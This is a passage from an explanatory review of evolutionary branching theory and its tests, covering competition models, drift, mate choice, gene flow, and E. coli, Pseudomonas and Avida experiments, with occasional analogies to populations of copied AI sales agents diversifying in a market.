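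The bell curve is the borderline case. In *How Gaussian competition leads to lumpy or uniform species distributions*, Pigolotti, López and colleagues (2008) studied functions of the form exp(−|x/σ|^p), which are pointed for p = 1, bell-shaped for p = 2 and increasingly box-like above that. They are positive definite only up to p = 2. Raising p from 2 to 2.1 was enough to produce clusters in their simulations. Clusters also appeared at exactly p = 2 when new types arose close to existing ones and the rarest types died out, as they would in an evolving population. The same procedure produced no clusters at p = 1. Models with Gaussian competition can therefore give opposite results because of details that their builders thought unimportant.

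Pigolotti and colleagues point out that competition cannot be flat-topped if two types compete only by using the same resources and the overlap in their use determines how strongly they compete, because the competition function is then always positive definite. Leimar and colleagues mention two processes that could produce a flat top, direct interference between individuals and apparent competition, in which one type harms another without sharing its food, for example by supporting a predator that eats both. In an AI market, agents that compete only for the same customers would resemble the case of overlapping resources, so the shape of competition alone would give little reason to expect clusters there. Limits on the trait or gaps in demand could still produce them.

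### Splits that start from a stable peak

A flat top can also let a split begin when the condition σC < σK fails. Doebeli and Ispolatov (2010), in *Continuously stable strategies as evolutionary branching points*, gave the food supply and the competition function the same flattened shape, exp(−½|x/σ|^s), each with its own width. For s = 2 both are ordinary bell curves. For larger *s*, a population at the peak still resists any rare mutant when σC is larger than σK. Yet two groups on opposite sides of the peak can coexist and then move apart, provided that

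σC < 2^((s−2)/s) · σK

For s = 4 the limit is about 1.41σK instead of σK. But neither group can grow from a single mutant. Both must first reach a threshold, after which the type at the peak dies out.

Doebeli and Ispolatov simulated this with s = 4, σK = 1, σC = 1.2 and a carrying capacity of 270 at the peak. Their formula puts the threshold at about 9 percent of the population, or 24 individuals, on each side. Random births and deaths carried the simulated population past that threshold, and it split. Their equations put the resulting types at about ±0.72, where no nearby mutant can invade either, so this split lasts. Without chance, a population divides only if it starts with a wide enough spread, and otherwise stays grouped around the peak.

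For these flatter curves, σC < σK is sufficient for branching but not necessary, and the outcome also depends on how varied the population is at the start. AI agents might be highly varied from the start, because a developer can launch very different versions on the same day.

### Chance in finite populations

Chance can also keep clusters going where the equations predict none. In the model in *Slow evolution towards generalism in a model of variable dietary range* (Butterworth and Rogers, 2026), each kind of food regrows, and consumers deplete the kinds in their diet. Consumers compete only through shared food, so the competition function is positive definite, and Butterworth and Rogers show that in an infinitely large population any clusters slowly fade into an even spread.

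Their simulations of finite populations gave a different result. When each consumer could eat 20 percent of the range of foods, the population quickly formed about five evenly spaced types, which together covered the range with little overlap. Random births and deaths constantly disturb the even spread, and some of the resulting patterns fade so slowly that new disturbances renew them before they disappear. Types sometimes died out or divided, but the population kept returning to five. A population that started with ten types soon lost one and then also moved to five, because each of the ten had only half as many members and was more likely to die out by chance.

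This persistence depended on a fixed breadth of diet. When Butterworth and Rogers let that breadth evolve, the population quickly settled into a set of types, and chance extinctions then slowly moved it towards broader diets. Specialists can therefore divide up a range of resources for a long time before generalists replace them. A single AI agent that could serve every kind of customer well might similarly displace a set of specialised ones.

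Chance does more damage at the start of a split, when the two new types are still almost identical. Birds at −0.02 and +0.02, with σC = 0.4, compete at 99.5 percent of full strength. If their numbers become unequal, the difference shrinks at a rate of only about 0.0025r, which takes roughly 400 time units when r = 1. In a population of 500, chance alone would eliminate one of two *identical* types in about 350 time units on average. The advantage of being rare is hardly strong enough at this stage to save either type.

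In *Delayed evolutionary branching in small populations*, Claessen, Andersson and colleagues (2007) tested how much this matters with a model loosely based on Arctic charr and other lake fish. Each fish divides its time between two habitats with different food, and feeds more efficiently in a habitat the more time it spends there. This division of time is inherited, and each offspring has one parent. The population evolves towards an equal division, which is a branching point. Claessen and colleagues then varied the volume of the lake, which changes the number of fish but not their average density or how they compete.

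A population in a lake with room for about 18,700 of these generalists had split into complete specialists after 8,600 generations. In a lake with room for about 750, the split took 69,000 generations. Random drift kept moving the smaller population away from the branching point, and new branches often died out before becoming distinct. *The effect of population size and recombination on delayed evolution of polymorphism* (2008), a later study of sexual populations, summarises the theory for asexual ones. According to that theory, the wait for a split grows steeply as the population shrinks, and below a critical size the population never splits. Wakano and Iwasa (2013), in *Evolutionary Branching in a Finite Population*, likewise found no branching in very small populations, because drift removes the variation that a split needs.

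At one generation a week, 8,600 generations would take about 165 years. The fish model changed the trait in tiny steps, with a standard deviation of 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and larger steps would probably make the split much faster. But a firm with a thousand agents is much closer in size to the small lake than to the large one. If its market changed every few months, the best intermediate aim might shift before two groups had separated.

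### Conditions for a split to start and to last

For a clonal population to begin splitting:

- Copies inherit the trait, with some variation.
- Competition weakens with distance along the trait faster than the resource supply does. For two bell curves this means σC < σK. Flatter curves allow somewhat wider competition if enough individuals already differ from the best single type.
- The population is large enough, and conditions stay the same for long enough, for two nearly identical branches to survive and separate.

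For the resulting types to last:

- Each type has an advantage when rare, and their numbers depend on enough separate factors. As Kisdi and Geritz (2016) explain, the number of types at equilibrium cannot normally exceed the number of resources or other factors through which they affect one another.
- Something keeps intermediates at a disadvantage, such as a limit on the trait, a fixed penalty on extreme types, separate habitats or a flat-topped competition function. Without this, clusters can persist only while the gaps fill slowly or chance keeps renewing them.
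- Copying produces intermediates more slowly than selection removes them.
- No generalist can use the whole range of resources well enough to replace the specialists.

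## Why interbreeding populations resist splitting

The conditions so far apply to offspring that copy a single parent. Birds have two parents, and that alone can prevent a split. Dieckmann and Doebeli also simulated a sexual population with random mating, in which birds choose partners without regard to bill size. The population evolved to the medium size, came under disruptive selection there and remained a single group for every combination of σK and σC, including those for which clones split.

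### How recombination refills the middle

Each simulated bird has five genes for bill size. Each gene comes in two versions, or alleles, called + and −, and a bird inherits one copy of each gene from each parent. Bill size depends only on how many of the ten copies are +, so there are eleven possible sizes. A parent passes on one of its two copies of each gene at random, independently of the other genes.

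If a bird with ten + copies pairs with a bird that has none, every chick gets five + copies and five − copies and has an exactly medium bill. When two birds from such crosses pair with each other, their young vary, but hardly any are as extreme as their grandparents:

| Number of + copies | Share of the young |
|---|---|
| 0 or 10 | 0.2% |
| 1 or 9 | 2.0% |
| 2 or 8 | 8.8% |
| 3 or 7 | 23.4% |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 65.6% |

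Even a population that had already split would soon merge again if its members began to pair at random. Suppose half the birds had ten + copies and half had none. Without selection, only 50 percent of the next generation would be at one extreme or the other, and only 14 percent of the generation after that.

Selection works against this mixing, but it is too weak because most of the extra young that extreme birds leave are not extreme themselves. In the simulation, bill size ranges from −0.5 to +0.5, σK is 1 and σC is 0.4. Once random mating has thoroughly mixed the alleles, a bird at +0.5 has fewer competitors than a medium-billed bird and dies at about 58 percent of the rate, so it leaves about 1.7 times as many young. But its partner is usually close to medium, so its chicks are on average halfway back to the middle, and only one in 32 has all ten + copies.

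Altered copies of a single AI agent avoid this mixing, but merging models can bring it back.

### Choosing partners by bill size

A sexual population can split if birds prefer partners like themselves. Dieckmann and Doebeli therefore added five more genes that determine how choosy a bird is. Birds with mostly + alleles at these genes prefer similar partners, birds with mostly − alleles prefer dissimilar ones, and birds with equal numbers mate at random. The birds all mated at random at first, so any preference had to evolve.

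In the first scheme, birds judge similarity by bill size. In the run shown, the population reached the medium bill size after about 50 generations. Choosiness had changed little until then, but it then rose quickly. After about 200 generations, the birds split into two groups that eventually almost stopped interbreeding.

A small-billed bird that mates only with small-billed partners has mostly small-billed chicks, which avoid the heavy competition among medium-billed birds. The chicks also inherit the alleles for choosiness, so those alleles spread with them. This only works while medium-billed birds still hatch and do badly. As Dieckmann and Doebeli (2004) point out in *Adaptive Dynamics of Speciation: Sexual Populations*, selection for choosiness depends on some interbreeding, though too much prevents the split.

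### Choosing partners by a neutral marker

In the second scheme, birds judge similarity by a marker that has no effect on feeding, such as plumage colour, which depends on five further genes. A preference for partners of the same colour keeps small-billed and large-billed birds from interbreeding only if colour and bill size are correlated, for example if most small-billed birds are red and most large-billed birds are blue. Recombination keeps breaking up this correlation. Under random mating, it halves the association between two genes on different chromosomes every generation.

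The simulated population split anyway, but only after about 1,150 generations. In a population of a few hundred birds, chance sometimes links a few colour alleles with a few bill-size alleles. Whether red goes with small bills or large ones, birds that choose mates by colour then have slightly fewer medium-billed chicks, so choosiness spreads. More choosiness strengthens the association, which makes choosiness more useful.

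In this case chance starts the split, whereas it delayed the split in small clonal populations. Chance has less effect in larger populations, so they take longer to split. When birds choose mates by bill size, population size makes no significant difference to how long the split takes.

The geneticist Joseph Felsenstein explained in 1981 why the two schemes differ so much. In what he called a one-allele mechanism, the same allele spreads through both emerging groups. An allele for "choose a partner with a bill like yours" has the right effect in small-billed and large-billed birds alike, so recombination can move it between the groups without harm. In a two-allele mechanism, each group needs a different allele, such as "choose red" in one and "choose blue" in the other. Any mixed pair can then produce young with the wrong combination, such as a small-billed bird that prefers the partners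 of large-billed ones.

Dieckmann and Doebeli's marker scheme needs both kinds of change, because the same choosiness alleles must spread in both groups while the colour alleles must differ between them. Felsenstein thought that mechanisms of the second kind, called two-allele mechanisms, rarely lead to a split. He also argued that without such genetic obstacles, biologists should expect "a different species on every bush".

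The 2004 chapter disputes part of this. It argues that Felsenstein's equations described an infinitely large population, which has no chance fluctuations to start the process. It also argues that recombination causes problems for one-allele mechanisms too. If several genes determine bill size, recombination among them still produces medium-billed young, whatever the mechanism of mate choice.

Some animals get the easier kind of preference as a by-product of how they feed. The chapter's example is the maggot fly *Rhagoletis*. Some of these flies prefer apple trees and others prefer hawthorns. A fly's choice of tree limits which mates it meets, so the same preference affects both its food and its partners.

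### Objections to the simulations

Dieckmann and Doebeli presented their results as evidence that competition for resources is likely to split sexual populations. Critics replied that the splits depended on favourable assumptions.

The most basic objection is that the simulated birds' range of bill sizes is too narrow for disruptive selection to fade. Polechová and Barton calculated that a randomly mating population with five genes and a range of ±0.5 can reach a variance of only 0.025. Even two completely separate groups at −0.5 and +0.5 would have a variance of only 0.25. The food supply could support a variance of 0.84, the value at which selection among clones fades away. The birds therefore remain under disruptive selection however they mate, which gives choosiness as much time as it needs to evolve.

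With a range of about ±2.9, the same five genes could produce the full 0.84 under random mating. Bill sizes would then spread out to match the food, and almost nothing would favour birds that were choosy about mates. Polechová and Barton consider wide ranges more realistic, because breeders have pushed most traits many standard deviations beyond their original variation.

Another objection is that choosy birds face no disadvantage in the simulation, because the program adjusts mating rates so that every bird mates equally often, however rare its preferred partners are. In most real populations, a bird with an unusual bill would have trouble finding a willing mate, which puts the types that a split requires at a disadvantage. Polechová and Barton cite a 2004 analysis by Mark Kirkpatrick and Scott Nuismer, who argued that this disadvantage removes rare types and holds back the evolution of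 choosiness. Polechová and Barton also found that when choosiness carries no disadvantage and is strong enough, it can make the variance of a trait grow without limit, even if there is no selection against intermediate values.

Gourbiere and Mallet (2005), in *Has adaptive dynamics contributed to the understanding of adaptive and sympatric speciation?*, quantified two of these points. With five to ten genes, the preference for similar partners had to be 2.5 to 5 times as strong to cause a split if rare types had trouble finding mates as it did if they had no trouble. Increasing the number of genes from five to 50 doubled the required strength if rare types had trouble finding mates, and raised it twentyfold if they did not. Dieckmann and Doebeli had tested fewer or slightly more genes, but never more than seven for any one trait.

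Gourbiere and Mallet also describe an alternative to choosiness. If the + alleles became dominant, a bird with one + and one − copy of a gene would look like a bird with two + copies. There would then be fewer medium-billed birds, even if the birds mated at random.

Mutation was also frequent in the simulations. Each inherited allele had a one in a thousand chance of flipping from + to − or back. In the marker scheme a bird has 30 such alleles, so about 3 percent of chicks carried a new mutation. In a 2005 review, David Waxman and Sergey Gavrilets questioned this assumption, among others. According to Gourbiere and Mallet, Waxman and Gavrilets argued that small changes to the models often prevent a split.

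### Replies from the defenders

In *What We Have Also Learned* (Doebeli, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2005), the defenders cited a series of models by different groups to argue that splits driven by competition are plausible in many settings. That does not answer the objection about range, because the models might share the same flaw. *Multimodal pattern formation in phenotype distributions of sexual populations* (Doebeli, Blok and colleagues, 2006) addressed the objection directly, using the genetic model that Polechová and Barton had used against the defenders. The model assumes a very large number of genes, so bill size has no fixed limits, and the bill sizes of any pair's young form a bell curve around the parents' average.

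They set σK to 2, σC to 1 and the standard deviation among one pair's offspring to 0.2. Random mating always led to a single peak. With a moderate preference for similar partners, the population settled into several peaks, with little interbreeding between them. With an extremely strong preference, it returned to a single peak, because it then behaved much like a clonal population in which the food supply and the competition function are both bell curves. When they gave both curves flatter tops, the separate peaks survived even the strongest preference.

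Polechová and Barton calculated a smooth, single-peaked equilibrium for this model. According to Doebeli, Blok and colleagues, that equilibrium exists, but Polechová and Barton had not checked whether a population would stay there. For moderate preferences, a population that starts very close to the equilibrium moves away and forms clusters.

In the same simulations, without competition that favours rare types, even the strongest mating preference never produced more than one peak in the distribution of bill sizes. It increased the variety of bill sizes, as Polechová and Barton had found, but did not divide the birds into groups.

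The reply to critics is less complete on the disadvantages of being choosy about mates. Doebeli, Blok and colleagues simulated populations of about 500 birds in which choosier birds were less fertile, and a perfectly choosy bird would have no young. Moderate choosiness still evolved, and the populations split in two. But birds that were equally choosy had the same reduction in fertility, whether their bills were common or rare. The critics were mainly concerned that rare types have more difficulty finding mates, and the researchers left that problem for later work.

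### An exact analysis with one gene

Simulations with many genes are hard to check because each run depends on a dozen or more settings. In *An Analytically Tractable Model for Competitive Speciation*, Pennings, Kopp and colleagues (2008) reduced the problem to a single bill-size gene with two alleles. Birds with two + alleles have large bills, birds with two − alleles have small bills, and birds with one of each have medium bills. With the extreme bill sizes at +*x* and −*x*, the ecology depends only on *x*, σK and σC.

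They proved a simple rule for this model. If choosiness has no direct cost, it increases whenever medium-billed birds have lower fitness than the extremes, and decreases whenever they have higher fitness. When all types mate equally often, their formulas give these outcomes for σK = 1 and σC = 0.4:

| Distance *x* from medium to each extreme | Where choosiness ends up |
|---|---|
| below 0.39 | complete separation |
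| 0.39 to 1.17 | partial separation, with some interbreeding |
| above 1.17 | random mating |

All three rows satisfy σC < σK, so this condition is necessary but not sufficient for a split in this model. Above 1.17, the extremes have so little food that medium-billed birds do better even when common. Between 0.39 and 1.17, medium-billed birds do badly when common but well when rare, because neither extreme competes strongly for medium seeds. Interbreeding then continues at whatever rate keeps the fitness of all three types equal. The threshold for a third type among clones was also 0.39, for the same reason.

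Pennings and colleagues then let males of rare types have fewer matings, while every female still found a mate eventually. At *x* = 0.5, the outcome then depends on how choosy the birds are at the start. If they mate at random, many birds have medium bills. The mating advantage of common types then favours medium-billed males, and choosiness stops rising when the population is only partly separated. If the birds are already choosy enough that few medium-billed ones hatch, the same advantage favours the extremes and the population splits completely. Simulated populations with a carrying capacity of 500 could move from partial to complete separation, but only if mutations were frequent and large. In some other cases, a small population lost one of its two alleles before it could split.

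This supports both sides. The objection about mutation rates holds where a population has to jump a barrier. Elsewhere, many small changes in choosiness are enough to take a population from random mating to complete separation, and a lower mutation rate only slows this down. Pennings and colleagues concluded that only measurements could show how often real populations meet the conditions, and in 2008 hardly any existed. Their model also leaves out any direct disadvantage to females of being choosy, so it does not settle that part of the dispute.

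### Gene flow between two habitats

In all these models the birds share one habitat. If a population occupies two habitats with different food, the result depends on how many individuals move between them. A standard calculation in population genetics uses haploid organisms, which have only one copy of each gene. Suppose that on an island, carriers of a local allele have an advantage. For every 1 offspring they leave, carriers of the mainland allele leave 1 − *s*. In every generation, newcomers from the mainland, all with the mainland allele, replace a fraction *m* of the islanders. If *p* is the share of islanders with the local allele, their share in the next generation is

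p′ = (1 − m) · p / (1 − s(1 − p))

The share stops changing when p′ = p, which gives

p = 1 − m/s

This is positive only if *m* is smaller than *s*. For example, with an advantage of *s* = 0.10:

- If newcomers replace 2 percent of the islanders per generation, the local allele settles at 1 − 0.02/0.10, or 80 percent. If its share somehow fell to 1 percent, it would be back near 80 percent after about 100 generations.
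- If newcomers replace 12 percent, the allele cannot persist. Starting from 80 percent, it falls to 1 percent in about 126 generations, even though its carriers do better on the island throughout.

Movement in both directions is less destructive than movement in one direction. Suppose two habitats of equal size exchange individuals, and selection in each favours a different allele by 10 percent. Both alleles survive at any rate of exchange, but the difference between the habitats shrinks as exchange increases. At 2 percent exchange, the favoured allele makes up about 84 percent of copies in its own habitat and 16 percent in the other. At 12 percent, the shares are about 58 and 42 percent. If selection is much weaker in one habitat than in the other, the allele favoured there can still disappear.

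Recombination makes the threshold harder to meet when an advantage depends on several genes. Suppose five genes each contribute 2 percent and newcomers replace 3 percent of the islanders. Among clones, the five local alleles stay together, with a combined advantage of almost 10 percent, and the local type settles at about 69 percent of the population. In a sexual population, recombination separates the alleles within a few generations, so each one's advantage is mostly its own 2 percent. That is less than the 3 percent arrival rate, so all five disappear.

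A preference for the home habitat reduces *m*, which can move a population back across the threshold. It can be what Felsenstein called a one-allele mechanism, since an allele for "stay where you hatched" works equally well in both places. If this preference cut movement to the island from 12 percent to 2 percent, the local allele in the example above would go from certain loss to a stable share of 80 percent.

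The one-gene calculation does not involve mixing two parents, so it applies equally to copied AI agents. Suppose one regional office of the sales firm has customers who reward patience, and a hard seller there leaves 10 percent fewer copies each week than a patient agent. If head office replaces 2 percent of the region's agents each week with its own hard sellers, patient agents settle at 80 percent. If it replaces 12 percent, patient agents almost disappear within about two and a half years, even though they still sell better in that region.

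## Experiments with bacteria and digital organisms

Bacteria reproduce by dividing, so each cell has a single parent and recombination does not hinder a population from splitting. Researchers can run the same experiment in many flasks at once, freeze samples and thaw them years later to compare ancestors with descendants. Self-copying computer programs have much the same advantages. Experiments with both have tested whether clonal populations split and whether the resulting types last.

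### *E. coli* on glucose and acetate

In *Experimental Evidence for Sympatric Ecological Diversification Due to Frequency-Dependent Competition*, Friesen, Saxer and colleagues (2004) grew 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one genetically uniform strain. They fed the bacteria glucose, a sugar, and acetate, a salt of the acid in vinegar. In experiments of this kind, researchers move about 1 percent of the liquid to fresh medium every day, and the bacteria double six or seven times before the next transfer.

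*E. coli* eats the glucose first, pauses while it adjusts its metabolism, and then eats the acetate. After 1,000 generations, all 12 populations produced colonies of widely varying size, and five contained two clearly distinct types. One type, which later papers call slow-switchers, grew better while glucose was present. The other, called fast-switchers, paused much more briefly before starting on acetate.

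Friesen and colleagues introduced each type at low numbers into a population of the other to test whether a type has an advantage when rare. According to *Can You Sequence Ecology?*, a commentary on later work with these bacteria, either type increases when rare, and the mixture settles at a stable equilibrium. A rare fast-switcher has little competition for the acetate because few of the slow-switchers around it are ready to use it when the glucose runs out. When fast-switchers are the majority, a slow-switcher has few competitors that grow as quickly on glucose.

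Every cell in these flasks is plastic, since it changes its diet during the day. Plasticity did not prevent the split, apparently because a cell that stays ready for acetate uses glucose less efficiently. Spencer, Bertrand and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive Diversification in Genes That Regulate Resource Use in Escherichia coli*, looked for this trade-off inside the cells. The ancestor and the slow-switcher shut down their acetate metabolism while they ate glucose, but the fast-switcher kept it running. In the fast-switcher, a stray piece of DNA had interrupted a gene that normally represses acetate metabolism. When Spencer and colleagues restored the ancestral gene, the fast-switcher's pause before switching to acetate became longer but was still shorter than the ancestor's. The broken gene did not shorten the pause in the ancestor, so it must work together with other mutations. It also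 made no measurable difference to growth on glucose. The experiment explained part of the fast-switcher's advantage on acetate, but not its disadvantage on glucose.

Competition also helps keep the two types distinct. In *Experimental demonstration of ecological character displacement*, which used ten similar populations, the types became more alike when researchers relaxed the competition between them.

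### The order of the mutations

Herron and Doebeli (2013), in *Parallel Evolutionary Dynamics of Adaptive Diversification in Escherichia coli*, traced the split genetically in three populations that had evolved for 183 days, or about 1,230 generations. They sequenced 16 frozen samples from each population, and two slow-switchers and two fast-switchers from near the end.

All six slow-switchers had mutations in the same three places: *spoT*, which affects how cells respond to stress; the *rbs* genes, which process another sugar; and *nadR*, which affects several metabolic pathways. The six cells came from four independent origins, because the two from one population shared no mutations. The fast-switchers had more mutations, 6 to 10 each, and differed more between populations. Of the 45 mutations in all the sequenced cells, 21 affected a gene or position that had also mutated in the same type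 of cell in another population.

The frozen samples revealed a similar sequence of events in each population:

1. Mutations in *spoT* and *rbs* spread among the slow-switchers. By generation 342, they had reached more than 65 percent of each population.
2. Because more cells were now slow to start on acetate, more of it was probably left over late in the day. Mutations that affect acetate and glucose metabolism then spread among the fast-switchers.
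3. After generation 500, at least five different *nadR* mutations appeared in each population.
4. More mutations spread among the fast-switchers.

None of these mutations took over an entire population. This can happen without any advantage to rare types, through clonal interference, in which several beneficial mutations arise in different cells of a large clonal population at about the same time and slow one another's spread. Herron and Doebeli acknowledge that clonal interference could explain most of the sequencing results taken alone. They reject it as the main explanation because earlier experiments with two of the three populations had found that the types were coexisting through frequency dependence. One mutation also spread as expected under frequency dependence. It quickly took over the fast-switchers in one population, then stopped spreading even though no better mutation had appeared.

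The *nadR* mutations are weaker evidence that the types were responding to each other. Herron and Doebeli note that mutations in this gene also appeared in all 12 populations of a separate experiment that supplied only glucose. The mutations may help bacteria that live on glucose whether or not fast-switchers are present.

These studies measured inheritance, the difference in diet and the advantage of being rare, but not the widths of competition and resource supply, whose ratio determines whether the bird model branches. Friesen and colleagues instead built a mathematical model of switching behaviour and found that branching was plausible in it. The experiments also violate the theory's assumption that mutations are rare and small. *rbs* deletions occur about five times in every 100,000 cell divisions, so an effective population of 33 million cells produces well over a thousand new ones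 per generation. A few mutations with large effects caused the split, and the slow-switchers stayed much closer to the ancestor than the fast-switchers did. Herron and Doebeli take this as proof that the theory is robust to large mutations. But the data also fit a simpler account, in which a mutant jumped to a poorly used food without the population first evolving to a branching point.

### When one type's waste is another's food

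Researchers supplied both foods in the glucose and acetate experiments, but the 12 populations of *E. coli* in biologist Richard Lenski's long-term experiment, which began in 1988, receive only glucose. By generation 6,500, one population, known as Ara-2, contained two types, although only one should survive if glucose were the only resource. Biologists named the types L and S because they form large and small colonies.

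The bacteria produce the second food themselves. When *E. coli* grows quickly on glucose, it releases acetate as waste. L grows faster on glucose, while S is better at using acetate and surviving after the food runs out. *Metabolic modelling in a dynamic evolutionary framework predicts adaptive diversification of bacteria* describes a direct test in which researchers grew L for 24 hours, removed the cells and found acetate in the remaining liquid. After growing S in that liquid, they could no longer detect any acetate.

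This makes S's food supply depend on the number of L cells. If L becomes more common, it releases more acetate and S gains. If S becomes more common, each S cell gets less acetate and its advantage shrinks. In the bird model, by contrast, the carrying capacity K(x) is fixed, and no bird creates a new kind of seed. Waste can support more than two types. *Microbial evolution in a simple unstructured environment* reports three types that evolved from a single clone on glucose and coexisted because they released and took up acetate and glycerol in different ways.

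The sales firm could have a similar by-product. If hard sellers leave many customers unwilling to deal with another pushy agent, those customers are a resource that only more patient agents can use, and their number grows with the number of hard sellers.

According to *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community*, L and S were still coexisting more than 70,000 generations into the experiment. That is more than 60,000 generations after the split, or about 25 years of daily transfers. Both types kept evolving, so each had many opportunities to produce a generalist that could replace both. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* notes that no such strain took over in more than 14,000 generations of coexistence, and attributes this to trade-offs between the abilities that the two types need.

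Ara-2 was less unusual than it first seemed. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes some of the other populations as more uniform, but warns that sequencing might reveal types that researchers had missed. Later sequencing found that 9 of the 12 populations had evolved two lineages that coexisted for tens of thousands of generations. The split can also begin again when S is grown without L. In *Rediversification Following Ecotype Isolation Reveals Hidden Adaptive Potential*, researchers grew the descendants of a single S cell from around generation 6,500 in 12 separate cultures. Within about 60 generations, two of the cultures contained both large and small colonies.

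### Falling advantages that never reach zero

A type whose advantage shrinks as it becomes common can coexist with its competitor only if that advantage disappears before the type takes over. Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, measured how often this happens among close relatives. They took five beneficial mutations from the early generations of Lenski's experiment, put them into the ancestor singly and in pairs, and had the resulting strains compete from starting shares of about 1, 20, 80 and 99 percent.

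The strain's advantage depended on its frequency in about 80 percent of the competitions, and in most of these it fell as the strain became more common. Lasting coexistence requires the advantage to change from positive to negative, and there were only two clear cases of this. In the others, the better strain would still have won, but more slowly.

Ascensao and colleagues explain much of this with a model in which two strains eat the same glucose. Suppose the ancestor grows at a rate of 1.0 per hour and a mutant at 1.1, and both get the same number of cells from a given amount of glucose. The daily hundredfold dilution means that growth continues until the population is 100 times larger, which takes ln(100)/*r* hours, where *r* is the growth rate of the majority. The mutant's advantage over one day, measured as the change in the logarithm of its ratio to the ancestor, is

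s = (1.1 − 1.0) · ln(100)/r

When the mutant is rare, *r* is 1.0, growth lasts 4.6 hours, and the ratio of mutants to ancestors rises by about 58 percent a day. When mutants are in the majority, they use up the glucose in 4.2 hours and the ratio rises by about 52 percent a day. The faster strain gains less when it is common because growth ends sooner, but it gains at every frequency. The two cases of possible coexistence must therefore involve some other interaction.

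In any test of AI agents, if a successful agent's earnings fell as its copies multiplied, that alone would not mean that a rival type could survive.

### Still and shaken flasks

Shaking kept the liquid uniform in the glucose and acetate experiments, so the types separated by diet rather than location. In 1998, Paul Rainey and Michael Travisano studied the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in unshaken flasks. *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations* describes the three main forms that evolved from the uniform ancestor. Smooth cells stayed in the liquid, while "wrinkly spreaders" formed a mat at the surface. "Fuzzy spreaders" seemed to live at the bottom, but later work found that they form surface rafts that repeatedly collapse. In shaken flasks, uniform populations produced no such diversity, and populations that had already diversified lost it.

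The bacteria also partly create these habitats. *New Insights into the Effects of Several Environmental Parameters* explains that the first colonists use up oxygen, which creates a gradient in the still liquid and gives cells at the surface an advantage. Mutants that overproduce cellulose stick together at the surface and reach the air. In standing flasks, this happens reliably within about a week.

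This resembles the model with separate patches more than the one with a smooth range of food. The comparison with shaken flasks shows that the habitats are necessary for these forms, but it does not measure whether each form has an advantage when rare. It also cannot separate the effects of breaking up the mats and evening out the oxygen, because shaking does both. Still liquid is not a general requirement, because *Pseudomonas* can diversify in uniform conditions if its medium contains a complex mixture of foods.

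Similar conditions do not guarantee a split in every organism. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* cites an experiment with 1,000 yeast populations, in which about 10 percent evolved two lasting types, one attached to the container wall and the other living at the bottom.

The presence of other species can also prevent a split. In *Co‐Existence Slows Diversification in Experimental Populations of E. coli and P. fluorescens*, Howells, Sezmis and colleagues (2025) grew the two species separately and together in standing tubes for eight weeks. Once a week, they mixed each tube thoroughly and moved a thousandth of it to fresh medium. *Pseudomonas* split into smooth and wrinkly types within a week in every uncontaminated tube, and both types lasted to the end. The wrinkly share rose from about 22 to 60 percent. Mixing once a week, unlike constant shaking, gave the habitats time to re-form.

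When *E. coli* grew alone, a heritable small-colony type evolved in all five tubes and made up about 27 percent of colonies on average. When *E. coli* shared a tube with *Pseudomonas*, no small-colony type evolved, even though *E. coli* outnumbered *Pseudomonas*. *Pseudomonas* may have already occupied the space or used the resources that the small-colony type needed. A firm's agents might likewise fail to split if another company's agents already served the customers at one end of the market.

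A population's history also affects how readily it diversifies. Buckling, Wills and Colegrave, in *Adaptation limits diversification of experimental bacterial populations*, let the most common *Pseudomonas* types evolve in isolation and found that they became fitter but much less able to diversify. Further experiments showed that this was not because the bacteria had become generalists or had lost their capacity to evolve.

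### Self-copying programs in Avida

*Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* (Chow, Wilke and colleagues, 2004) describes a comparable experiment with computer programs. In the software environment Avida, each program is a list of 100 instructions that copies itself, with an average of one mutation in every two copies. Most mutations are harmful. Avida had room for 3,000 programs in this experiment, and each new program replaced another at random.

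A program can copy itself faster by earning energy. It receives numbers as input and earns energy if it outputs the result of one of nine logical operations, such as AND or NOT. Each operation draws on its own resource, which flows in at a constant rate. The more programs perform an operation, the less energy each one earns from it. The first program in every run could copy itself but could not perform any of the operations.

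Chow and colleagues varied the inflow over six orders of magnitude, with 25 runs at each rate. They counted types by grouping closely related programs. *Speciation in Digital Organisms* (Chow, 2005) gives further results, including those from runs in which resources were never depleted.

| Inflow of each resource, in units per time step | Average number of types | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1 | Performing an operation costs more than it earns |
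| 10 | about 3.5 | Neglected resources repay the programs that use them |
| 100 to 1,000 | about 3 | Same, though the resources are less scarce |
| 100,000 | about 1 | Resources hardly run down, so the fastest copier wins |
| Unlimited | usually 1 | Rewards do not fall however many programs use them |

With unlimited resources, the programs compete only for the 3,000 places, so one type usually takes over. Nine kinds of resource allow coexistence only if the programs deplete them.

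Chow set the threshold for counting two groups of relatives as separate types at the value that classified 75 percent of the runs with unlimited resources as having a single type. The count in those runs is therefore not an independent finding. The other runs used the same threshold, so the rise and fall in the number of types is better evidence. In a typical run at an intermediate inflow, the family tree also had several deep branches that lasted to the end. At the lowest and highest inflows, all the survivors shared a recent ancestor.

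To test whether each type had an advantage when rare, Chow took a run that had produced six types and turned off mutation. She introduced each type in turn, in small numbers, to a community of the other five. Each one increased, and the community always returned to the same proportions. The types used different combinations of resources, and each used at least one resource more than any other type did.

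No run produced nine types, one for each resource. Many programs performed several operations, particularly the easy ones, which left fewer resources for newcomers. New types also sometimes drove out two old ones at once. When 25 runs at an inflow of 10 continued for twice the usual time, the average number of types stayed at about 3.5.

Chow also started some runs with generalists that could already perform all nine operations. Their descendants lost abilities and specialised, and the number of types again peaked at intermediate inflows. In Butterworth and Rogers's model, by contrast, generalists slowly replaced specialists. One likely reason for the difference is that each operation in Avida takes up instructions and processing time, so abilities that bring little reward slow a program down.

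The Avida experiment recorded ancestry exactly and measured negative frequency dependence directly, but the experimenters chose the resources and rewards. Unlike bill sizes, the nine operations do not lie along one smooth scale, so there is no obvious width of competition to compare with a width of supply, and the experiment cannot test the branching condition σC < σK.

It does show that a population need not be huge to split. In some runs with intermediate inflows, the number of types rose with population size but began to level off at about 300 programs. Below that, chance often eliminated new types before they could become established. The fish model needed far larger populations to split quickly, but its trait changed in tiny steps. A mutation in Avida can give a program a new ability all at once. If rewriting a sales agent's instructions can change its aim just as abruptly, a firm's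 population of a thousand agents might be large enough to split.

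## Sticklebacks, finches and crater-lake cichlids

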